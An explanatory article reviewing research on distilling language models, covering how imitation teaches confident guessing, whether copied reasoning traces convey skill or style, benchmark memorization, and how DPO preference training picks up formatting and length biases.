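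### How copying can teach a student to guess

If a student learns to answer confidently long before it learns the facts, it will give confident answers about things it doesn't know. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, argued that this follows from imitation itself whenever the demonstrator is better informed. Gao had human demonstrators in mind, but the argument applies equally to a teacher model. The demonstrator's answer depends on some piece of information *h*. The student cannot see *h*, so the best it can do is to average over the possibilities:

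$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here *x* is the answer and *P*(*h*) is the probability the student assigns to each possible value of *h*. Drawing an answer from this average is the same as picking a value of *h* at random according to those probabilities, then answering as if it were established. The student therefore states a guess with the certainty it copied from the teacher.

In an invented example, a teacher model correctly names the city where each of 100 people was born. The student has learned the answer for 60 of them. For the other 40, it has learned only that 40% of such people come from Paris, 30% from Lyon, 20% from Lille and 10% from Nice. Each reply counts as one token.

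On a question the student can't answer, its lowest possible average loss is 1.28, which it reaches by giving the four cities exactly those probabilities. If it instead gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.60 and divides the remaining 0.40 among the cities in the same proportions, its loss rises to 2.20. Because the teacher never writes "I don't know", training removes that reply even though it would be the honest one.

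If the student then always gives its most probable answer, it names Paris for all 40 people and is right about 16 of them. In total it gets 76 right and 24 wrong, all stated with equal confidence. A student that answered "I don't know" for those 40 would get 60 right and none wrong, but it would rank lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

Examples in which the teacher admits ignorance solve only part of the problem, because they show the limits of the teacher's knowledge, not the student's. Gao also describes the reverse case, in which a student that knows more than its teacher learns to hide the extra knowledge. This wastes ability but is usually less dangerous.

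In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied the argument to distillation. He compared a pretrained model to a graph of connected facts. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, fine-tuning on a question about it teaches the model to answer from facts in the graph. But if the graph lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, fine-tuning on the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to give a title even when the graph doesn't contain one. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, would make things up more often. He proposed including examples that express uncertainty, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it.

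### Testing the guessing account

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a precise version of this idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that when a model cannot learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, it learns the single "blind guess" that gives the lowest loss across all of them, and gives that guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

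In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training dataset, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions that it knew well, the model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the probabilities it gave to B and C each moved towards 50%. A model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter.

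Training can also change a model's fallback answer to an admission of ignorance. When all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were labeled "I don't know", a model gave that answer more often as trivia questions became harder for it. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity did not have this effect.

Reinforcement learning followed the same rule. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random choice among four letters averaged −1.75 points (a quarter of 2, minus three-quarters of 3). When declining to answer also lost 3 points, guessing scored better, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining carried no penalty, it increasingly declined. These results support both Gao's argument and Schulman's remedy well, although the tasks were short questions with one correct answer.

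To put a number on the harm that unknown facts do, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets with different shares of them and fitted this equation to its test accuracy, in per cent:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned to reproduce, and *U* is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, a model that has learned only the known ones should score about 40.6%, and one that has also learned the unknown ones should score 36.4%. The pattern also held, more weakly, for kinds of question that were absent from the training data.

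Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts from the data. Another experiment replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". At its best, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong. The model trained on the "I don't know" answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, that is about 36% right and 22% wrong, or seven points fewer correct answers and 35 points fewer errors.

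One of their results suggests that fine-tuning teaches more than style. Training on facts that the base model always recalled gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts it recalled only sometimes gave 43.6%. The format was identical, so the choice of facts must have changed how well the model could use its existing knowledge.

### Guessing or forgetting

Test accuracy may also fall because new facts disturb old ones. Kaplan and colleagues compared this explanation with a general habit of guessing by teaching a model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names built from those of real cities, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds train the model to answer questions about things it has never encountered, so if a habit of guessing were responsible, they should reduce accuracy by similar amounts.

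They did not. With a million new facts, the city-like names cut accuracy on known facts by as much as 39 points, while the random identifiers cut it by no more than 4. The researchers then used 10,000 facts and made some of the city-like names progressively more random:

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
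| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| With one random token | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| With two random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that stores each fact as a link between a subject and an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score for "Greece" on every other subject, in proportion to the similarity between the model's internal representations of that subject and Bergadena. The representations of Milan and Bergadena are similar, so Milan's score for "Greece" may overtake its score for "Italy". Learning a fact about a random identifier changes Milan's scores less because the identifier's representation is less similar to Milan's.

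This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, and it makes Gekhman and colleagues' accuracy figures weaker evidence for guessing. But it concerns questions the model could once answer. Gao and Schulman were mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer, and Kang and colleagues' experiments still support their view of those. A student model may show both effects, inventing an obscure person's birthplace and forgetting a famous person's.

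The harm from training on new facts also depends on whether they are mixed with familiar ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about their birth and death years, degree subjects and universities. When every training example of one kind, such as degree subjects, was new to the model, its accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half, even for people it knew about. A few unfamiliar examples did more harm alone than when mixed with familiar ones. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it answered, but training on a small number of known facts near the end largely restored that attention. A student that copies a specialist teacher in a field it barely knows may therefore be at particular risk of losing accuracy.

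Kaplan and colleagues also tested training on text that a teacher had actually written, by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples. A Llama model judged the student's conversation, and the researchers separately tested the student on facts that were not in its training data.

| Training | Answers the judge preferred | Accuracy on facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
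| With a penalty for drifting from earlier probabilities | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary imitation increased the judge's preference for the student but lowered the student's accuracy by 2.5 points, a small loss that the other two methods avoided. Training only the attention layers produced more than two-thirds of the preference gain and raised factual accuracy by four points, so most of the preference gain did not depend on the changes that damaged the student's recall.

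## What students learn from copied reasoning

Style and competence are harder to separate in a reasoning trace than in an ordinary answer. A student that writes "Wait, let me check" has copied one of its teacher's phrases. It has also learned a way to catch errors if it then redoes a multiplication, but not if it only repeats its mistake.

Student models trained on R1's reasoning traces solved far more contest problems than before, so they gained more than its style. Researchers disagree about why they improved. The students may have learned to reason from the steps in the traces, or the traces' overall structure may have been enough to get them to use skills their base models already had.

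### Traces written to a template

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested how much of a student's gain from copied reasoning comes from the form of that reasoning. They studied 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and found four recurring stages: restating the problem, exploring approaches, checking results and putting the solution together. Phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if" marked the transitions between stages.

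They then built two training sets of about 18,000 examples each, covering mathematics, science, logic and coding. R1 wrote the traces for one set. GPT-4o, an ordinary assistant, wrote the traces for the other, using a prompt that described the four stages and listed the phrases. They kept only traces that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned three existing assistants on each set. A third set contained templated traces with wrong final answers, and a fourth contained answers without traces. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

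| Training | MATH-500: Llama 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen 32B | AIME 2024: Llama 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o's templated traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Templated traces, wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
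| Answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

On MATH-500, the templated traces produced 87% of the gain from R1's traces for the Llama student, 95% for Ministral and 54% for Qwen. On graduate-level science questions, they produced a little under 60% of the gain for all three. Qwen's two AIME scores differ by two problems out of only 30.

GPT-4o solved only 16.7% of the AIME problems even when it used the template itself, but its 8B student solved 33.3% and its 32B student 46.7%. The students can hardly have copied skill that their teacher lacked, so this result fits the view that fine-tuning brings out existing ability. The filtering also helped, since the researchers gave GPT-4o up to five attempts at each training problem and discarded its failures.

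"Style over substance" is too strong a description of the experiment, though. GPT-4o was prompted to test its intermediate results and to backtrack if something didn't fit. A trace that follows those instructions contains real checks, which are more than style because they add claims to the answer. The experiment does establish that a student can learn much of this behaviour from a teacher with no special training in reasoning.

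Students trained on traces with wrong answers improved, but on MATH-500 they gained only 41% to 52% as much as students trained on templated traces with correct answers. Lippmann and Yang acknowledge that the reasoning in the wrong-answer traces is correct until the final answer, and they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning.

### Wrong answers and unrelated steps

Later work found that wrong answers did even less harm. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares students trained on 22,222 traces with correct answers and on 25,778 with incorrect ones. The incorrect traces produced most of the improvement in mathematics, and correctness also mattered little in science, coding and general reasoning. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), a stronger model's traces with wrong answers could teach a student more than correct solutions written by people. The paper attributes this to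 the model's text being closer to what the student would write, which is consistent with Qian and colleagues' finding about notation.

A wrong final answer is a poor measure of what a student can learn from a trace. If a 100-step solution has one error near the end, the student still trains on dozens of sound steps and perhaps several sensible attempts at checking. These results therefore don't rule out that students learn reasoning from the correct parts of a trace.

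Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that training on incorrect samples or removing reasoning keywords had little effect, while the structure of the traces was critical. The keyword result counts against the narrowest version of the style account, in which a student needs only its teacher's vocabulary, because removing the keywords should then have hurt the student's performance.

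*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained some models from scratch on problems with traces that a formal solver could verify, and others on problems paired with unrelated traces. The second group solved about as many problems as the first, and did better on unfamiliar kinds. Because these models had no pretraining, the traces could not have been drawing on skills learned earlier. Writing any intermediate text may help by giving a model more computation before it has to answer. It is unclear whether the finding extends to large pretrained models, which have already learned meanings for the words in a trace.

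### Ten worked solutions

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut the training data to ten worked solutions for each test. The student was the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the teacher was the assistant that Qwen's developers had made from that model. The researchers also damaged the ten examples in various ways and trained a separate student on each version. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

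| Ten training examples | Average accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.76 | – |
| Correct worked solutions | 64.04 | 100% |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.58 | 94% |
| Steps out of order | 52.36 | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 51.62 | 53% |
| Working that doesn't match the final answer | 46.74 | 34% |
| Final answers only | 8.30 | none |

Ten solutions can't teach much mathematics, and the researchers conclude that the student mainly learned a format, which the wrong-answer result supports. But the other damaged examples also looked like worked solutions, and training on them lost between 44% and 66% of the gain, so the content of the working, or at least its coherence, evidently mattered.

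The last row also shows that "format" understates what the student learned. A student that has learned to give only an answer must do the whole calculation before it writes its first token. The same base model solved far more problems when it had room to write out its steps.

Another explanation is that this particular base model had already learned the mathematics. The researchers' own comparison supports this. On a slightly larger set of six tests, the ten solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 34.5 to 57.3 and its 1.5B relative's from 24.1 to 46.9. They raised Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 3.6 to 11.2, and a 7B Mistral model's from 3.7 to 3.9. If the solutions worked by teaching a format that any model could use, the Llama and Mistral scores should have risen more.

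That comparison has weaknesses. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, also barely improved, but its scores on four of the six tests did not change, so the training may have failed to affect it. The team also used a lighter training method, which adjusts only a small number of added weights, for models above 7B, including the Llama model.

More data did not help the Qwen student. Its average on four tests was 65.3 with about ten examples from each source and 64.2 with 2,500. The researchers take this as a sign that imitating a format soon stops helping. But the teacher scored only 66.8 on the same tests, so with about ten examples from each source the student was already within 1.5 points of it and had little left to gain by copying.

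### Skill or remembered answers

Qwen models may also have seen the test problems during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

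In one example, the general Qwen2.5-7B model was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many values of *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems verbatim.

In reinforcement learning, even random rewards had seemed to improve Qwen's mathematics. Wu and colleagues tested this with a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards reliably improved performance but random rewards did not. A similar test on new problems would show how much of the ten-example gain comes from recall.

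They also found that the usual chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, sharply lowers the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model had without the template. The ten-example study may also have used too low a starting score, because it reports two scores for the untrained model on its College Math test, 21.6 and 37.5. Using the higher score shrinks the gain on that test from 26 points to 10.

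Memorised problems can't explain all the results from copied traces. Lippmann and Yang's Llama and Ministral students gained more on MATH-500 than their Qwen student, but the Qwen student also had the least room to improve.

### How long a student thinks

If a student model has learned how its teacher reasons, it should spend more effort where the teacher would. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* by comparing the length of models' reasoning traces with the time people took on the same problems, which included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes.

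The researchers measured the correlation between human solving time and the logarithm of the number of tokens a model wrote, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, and it averaged 0.34 for six of its students and 0.53 for six ordinary assistants from the same model families. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but divided it differently among the problems. The researchers conclude that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning without learning when length is useful.

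They also report that students inflate their traces by a constant factor of about 2.44, regardless of how complex a problem is. The figure comes from comparing the tokens each student used per correct answer with the tokens its baseline used. It describes an average for each model, and it can't describe individual problems as well. If *C* is the length of the baseline's trace and every trace grew by the same factor, then

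$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log C + \log 2.44$$

If the students had lengthened every trace by the same amount, their correlation would have stayed at the baselines' 0.53, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. It was only 0.34, so they must have lengthened some traces much more than others.

In the same study, however, the students averaged 90.0% accuracy across the six tasks, compared with 85.7% for the baselines. Every student scored higher than its own baseline.

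| Task | Baselines | R1's students |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numbers | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Arithmetic in words | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Syllogisms | 83.9% | 96.4% |
| Logical consistency | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Relations between items | 78.7% | 87.2% |
| Everyday causal judgements | 64.8% | 67.1% |

The students made about 30% fewer errors than the baselines, and improved most on syllogisms and relational problems, which require deduction. These gains are hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim of a collapse in function. Human solving time is also a questionable standard for a machine, since different problems may be difficult for it. The correlations are good evidence that the students did not inherit R1's way of distributing effort, but little evidence of whether the extra effort helped.

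The comparisons also do not show that distillation damaged an ability the students once had. DeepSeek trained five of the six students from base models rather than from the assistants used as baselines, so most of the comparisons are between separate models trained from the same base, not between one model before and after distillation.

### More flexible reasoning after 920 examples

The best case that students learn more than the appearance of reasoning comes from Hu, Lu and colleagues' *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025). They published a later version as *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026). They collected 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 solve each one once, and fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on all the results, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers.

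| Contest | Base model, one attempt | Base model, any of eight attempts | Student, one attempt | Student with some words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 46.9 | 61.2 | 50.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 34.6 | 26.4 |

The student also beat three models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. Memorization is unlikely to explain the last two rows, because both contests took place after Qwen2.5's release. Wu and colleagues also gave the smaller Qwen models 60% of each AIME 2025 problem and found no verbatim recall.

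The student solved more problems in one attempt than the base model did in eight, which suggests that it had gained some ability. But the base model's answers to AIME 2025 averaged about 1,100 tokens and the student's about 15,000, so even eight attempts by the base model used far fewer tokens than one by the student.

This student wrote more on harder problems, unlike the students Hu, Peng and colleagues describe. Its answers were about 7 times as long as the base model's on MATH-500 and 17 times as long on the HMMT contest, so the ratio was far from constant.

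The student had copied R1's manner, often using words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which were nearly absent from the base model's answers. To test whether these words mattered, the researchers blocked the student from writing them. Its scores fell but stayed well above the base model's. In one problem, it switched to Chinese to say that its method might be slow and that there might be a better one. It had learned to reconsider an approach and could do so without R1's usual phrases.

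GPT-4o counted how often the student changed its approach or questioned its own work. On AIME 2024, blocking the words reduced changes of approach from 7.9 to 4.4 per answer. The words seem to help start these steps, though GPT-4o may also miss more of the steps when the familiar phrases are absent.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* compared the internal states of Qwen models before and after fine-tuning and found patterns linked to self-reflection and to checking calculations. Some were unique to the distilled models and could be used to make a model think longer or answer more directly. This is some evidence that fine-tuning changed more than the models' wording, although it may be hard to tell a pattern that makes a model reflect from one that makes it sound reflective.

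Training on R1's traces can make a student worse. When Yang, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten of them, its average score on six tests fell from 34.5 to 31.2. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other studies in which small students learned better from short solutions and got sharply worse after training on even a little long-trace data. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, a LessWrong post, attributes such losses to models reasoning poorly in an unfamiliar style. In its experiments, Qwen models trained on a Llama model's answers stopped writing mathematics in their usual notation. A few traces may disrupt a student's own habits without being enough to teach it to use the teacher's well.

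### Agents that inherit a teacher's habits

Students can also copy what a teacher does. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a booking system or a code editor, to carry out a task. Much of its behaviour is optional. To cancel a flight, every successful agent must call the cancellation tool, but only some double-check the reservation first. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a similarity measure that gives weight to such choices and leaves out the tools that every successful agent must use.

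Researchers fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's customer-service tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to R1 fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Improvement at the tasks alone should have made it more similar to both. The researchers had wanted to include R1's Qwen students, but those models succeeded at too few of the tasks to compare, so whatever they learned about mathematics from R1's traces did not make them capable agents.

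Sharing a teacher's habits is not reliable evidence that a student model shares its skill. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026), a coding agent trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work shared its teacher's strong tendency to create a new file and immediately run a test. On a measure where 0 means that two agents use the same mix of actions, the student was 0.25 from its teacher, compared with about 0.52 for different generations of the same model family. The student worked about as much like its teacher when it succeeded as when it failed, sharing 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use in successful attempts and 19.3% in failed ones. Oderinwale suggests that copying the teacher's procedure could improve success rates, but a difference of about one percentage point in a single pair of models is very little evidence for that.

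### Tests that separate the readings

A higher score on MATH-500 can't show whether a student model gained new skill, because the improvement could also come from skill the base model already had or from memorized answers. Testing on new problems rules out memorized answers, and testing several base models shows how much the result depends on the existing skill of any one of them.

A fair comparison between a student and its base model also has to equalize how much they think. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examines students that are supposed to answer directly, without a reasoning trace. An Olmo model gained 3.6 points when its teacher was a copy of itself and 13.8 when the teacher was a version trained to think at length. The paper attributes such gains to students starting to think at length even with thinking switched off, rather than to better direct answers. To control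 for this, the base model would get as many tokens as the student, spread over longer answers or more attempts. If it then caught up, the student would have learned mainly to think for longer.

Another test is to check the steps on problems harder than those in training. A student that has learned to reason, and not just to imitate the look of reasoning, should still produce valid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models trained on valid solutions to school arithmetic problems almost always gave valid working on similar problems. On the hardest problems, however, 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and went wrong only in how they related the quantities. For example, a trace might correctly double Carl's apples when the problem says that Ann has twice as many as Bob. The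 paper cautions that a model may still have done useful reasoning internally, so this test is better at exposing false explanations than at proving that a student can't reason.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes giving a student part of a teacher's correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the problem. Also running this test on the base model would show which steps it could take before distillation. Planting an error in the partial solution would test more directly whether the student had learned to check its work. If it had learned only to write "wait", it would do so and continue without finding the error.

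## What a student learns from a teacher's preferences

In preference distillation, a student may be trained only on which of two answers its teacher preferred, and not on anything the teacher wrote. Unlike a student trained on reasoning traces, it then can't copy the teacher's steps. It may become more competent if the preferred answers are more accurate, but if they are mostly just longer and tidier, it will learn to write long, tidy answers.

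### From graded answers to a trained student

The best-known early example is Zephyr, a 7B model that the company Hugging Face released in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, describe how they built it from the base model Mistral 7B:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written. This is ordinary imitation.
2. They took 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers to each prompt from four different models.
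3. GPT-4, the teacher at this stage, had scored every answer on qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions.
4. For each prompt, they paired the answer that had the highest average score with one of the other three, picked at random.
5. They trained the student to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The imitation step had already passed on some unwanted style. An early version of the student opened answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, and the team had to filter such replies out of the data. But the step was necessary, because a copy trained only with DPO couldn't handle the chat format and scored 4.76 out of 10 in conversation, compared with 7.00 for one trained with both.

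The DPO loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred answer (the winner) and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the rejected one (the loser). *p*<sub>student</sub> is the probability the student gives to a whole answer, the product of its probabilities for each token. *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability from a frozen copy of the student, saved before this stage of training. σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. *β*, which was 0.1 for Zephyr, controls how far the student moves from the frozen copy.

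The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first rises relative to the second.

### A pair that differs only in layout

Suppose the prompt again asks for the capital of Tanzania. The rejected answer is "The capital is Dodoma.", which is five tokens long. The preferred answer is equally correct but 25 tokens long, because it has a bold heading, a list with "Dodoma" as its only item, and the closing line "I hope this was helpful."

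At the start, the student and the frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. With invented figures, consider two things the student could learn next:

- **The layout.** The log-probability of each of the preferred answer's other 24 tokens rises by 0.2, and that of each of the rejected answer's other four falls by 0.2. The gap is now 5.6. Multiplied by *β*, that is 0.56, and the loss falls to 0.45.
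- **The fact.** The probability of "Dodoma" rises from 0.05 to 0.50 in both answers. This adds 2.3 to both logarithms, so the gap remains 0 and the loss does not change.

A tenfold improvement in the student's knowledge earns nothing, because both answers contain the fact. The result is different if the rejected answer names Dar es Salaam and learning the fact also lowers that city's probability from 0.60 to 0.20:

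| What the student learns | Loss if both answers say Dodoma | Loss if the rejected answer says Dar es Salaam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The layout | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The fact | 0.69 | 0.54 |

DPO therefore rewards a fact only when the two answers disagree about it, and even then the layout may have more influence. Length also matters, because every token in an answer contributes to the gap. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that longer answers receive larger updates under DPO and can dominate training. Their alternative loss divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, but it did not reliably make students more concise. With Mistral 7B as the base model, a student trained with this loss gave answers on one test that were 26% longer than those of a DPO student.

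### What preference training did for Zephyr

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. Llama-2-Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on human preferences, scored 6.86. On MMLU, Llama-2-Chat scored higher, 69.8 to Zephyr's 61.4. Zephyr solved only 12.7% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, according to Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* page. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that Zephyr was much worse than commercial models at mathematics and coding, and that GPT-4 as a judge favours wordy answers and models distilled from GPT-4.

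Those are scores for the finished model, so they don't separate the effect of preferences from that of imitation. One pass of DPO through the preference data raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00 and the AlpacaEval win rate against text-davinci-003 from 85.7% to 86.1%. The team calls both increases large, but the AlpacaEval increase is well within the reported uncertainty of about 1.2 points. Three passes brought the win rate to 90.6%.

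Tunstall and colleagues do not report knowledge or arithmetic scores from before preference training. Meng and colleagues do for their own student, which they trained from the same base model on the same two datasets:

| Test | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length) | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 28.1 | 21.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.4 | 53.1 |

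The conversation score nearly doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly and the arithmetic score fell by more than a fifth. These three results seem to fit the Berkeley team's account of imitation, but the rise on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, does not. Meng and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained examples that stress truthfulness, which is plausible because GPT-4 had graded the answers partly on honesty.

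Arithmetic scores also fell in all three of the other models they trained with DPO, by only 0.2 points in one case but from 68.7% to 49.8% in another. One explanation they consider is that the loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer has become less likely. This would be especially harmful in mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single token. They also mention the training settings and mismatched chat templates as possible causes. Training on preference data doesn't always lower arithmetic scores, since a different preference loss, KTO, raised the Mistral student's score from 28.1% to 38.5%.

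One of Zephyr's sample answers shows both an improvement and a new mistake. A startup invests $8,000 in software in its first year and half as much in its second. The student trained only by imitation gave the two-year total as $16,000. After DPO, it listed both amounts and correctly answered $12,000. When asked about the third year, with the amount halving again, it correctly gave $2,000 but added a three-year total of $12,000, when the amounts it listed add up to $14,000. Tunstall and colleagues say they chose this example to illustrate better mathematics.

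### How few biased pairs it takes

Real preference data mixes pairs that differ in layout with pairs in which one answer is actually better. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in UltraFeedback, the source of Zephyr's preferences, the preferred answers average 198 words and the rejected ones 175. It found larger gaps in other collections. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suspect the gap is smaller in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 graded specific qualities instead of giving one overall verdict.

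They then tested how much biased data is needed to change a reward model. They removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained bold text or lists, then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in that the preferred one had the formatting. After training, they measured how often the reward model favoured the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer, which an unbiased model would do half the time.

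| Format-only pairs added | Favours bold text | Favours lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of the data | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, made the reward model favour lists more than two-thirds of the time. These pairs were unusually clear examples of the bias because the answers differed only in format. In ordinary data, the same bias would be mixed with differences in quality, so each pair would probably have a smaller effect.

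Models trained with these reward models also picked up the bias. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B write five answers to each prompt, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The trained model used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model's training data had contained neither. The increase was greater when the model repeatedly wrote new answers and trained on their scores. In that setup, a model that happens to add a list gets a higher score, so it writes more lists in the next round and gets more high scores.

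Developers can largely correct format bias in preference data if they look for it. Deleting every pair with formatted answers removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. A better method gave the reward model two scores, one for quality and one to absorb the effect of formatting, and used only the quality score afterwards. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on most kinds of question.

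### Learning from two weak answers

Preference training can also push a student well beyond anything in its data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows this with formatting. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two taught it to keep adding headings instead of aiming for three. The average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading.

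Geng and colleagues propose that the same mechanism can improve competence. They hypothesize that the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one in some useful way, even if it is no better than what the student can already write.

The main experiment by Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through imitation training but not preference training. The standard recipe for preference training uses answers from models as large as 72B and has GPT-4o grade them, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead took every preferred answer from a 3B Qwen model and every rejected answer from a 1.5B one, without using a judge.

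| Test | Student before | Trained on 3B over 1.5B | Trained on the standard data | The 3B model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.5 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 | 15.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 17.8 |
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 57.5 |

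These results are the best evidence that preferences teach more than style. Scores rose on tests where an attractive layout doesn't help, and the cheap data worked as well as the expensive data. However, the conversation score almost tripled, growing far more than any other, while recall of facts barely changed.

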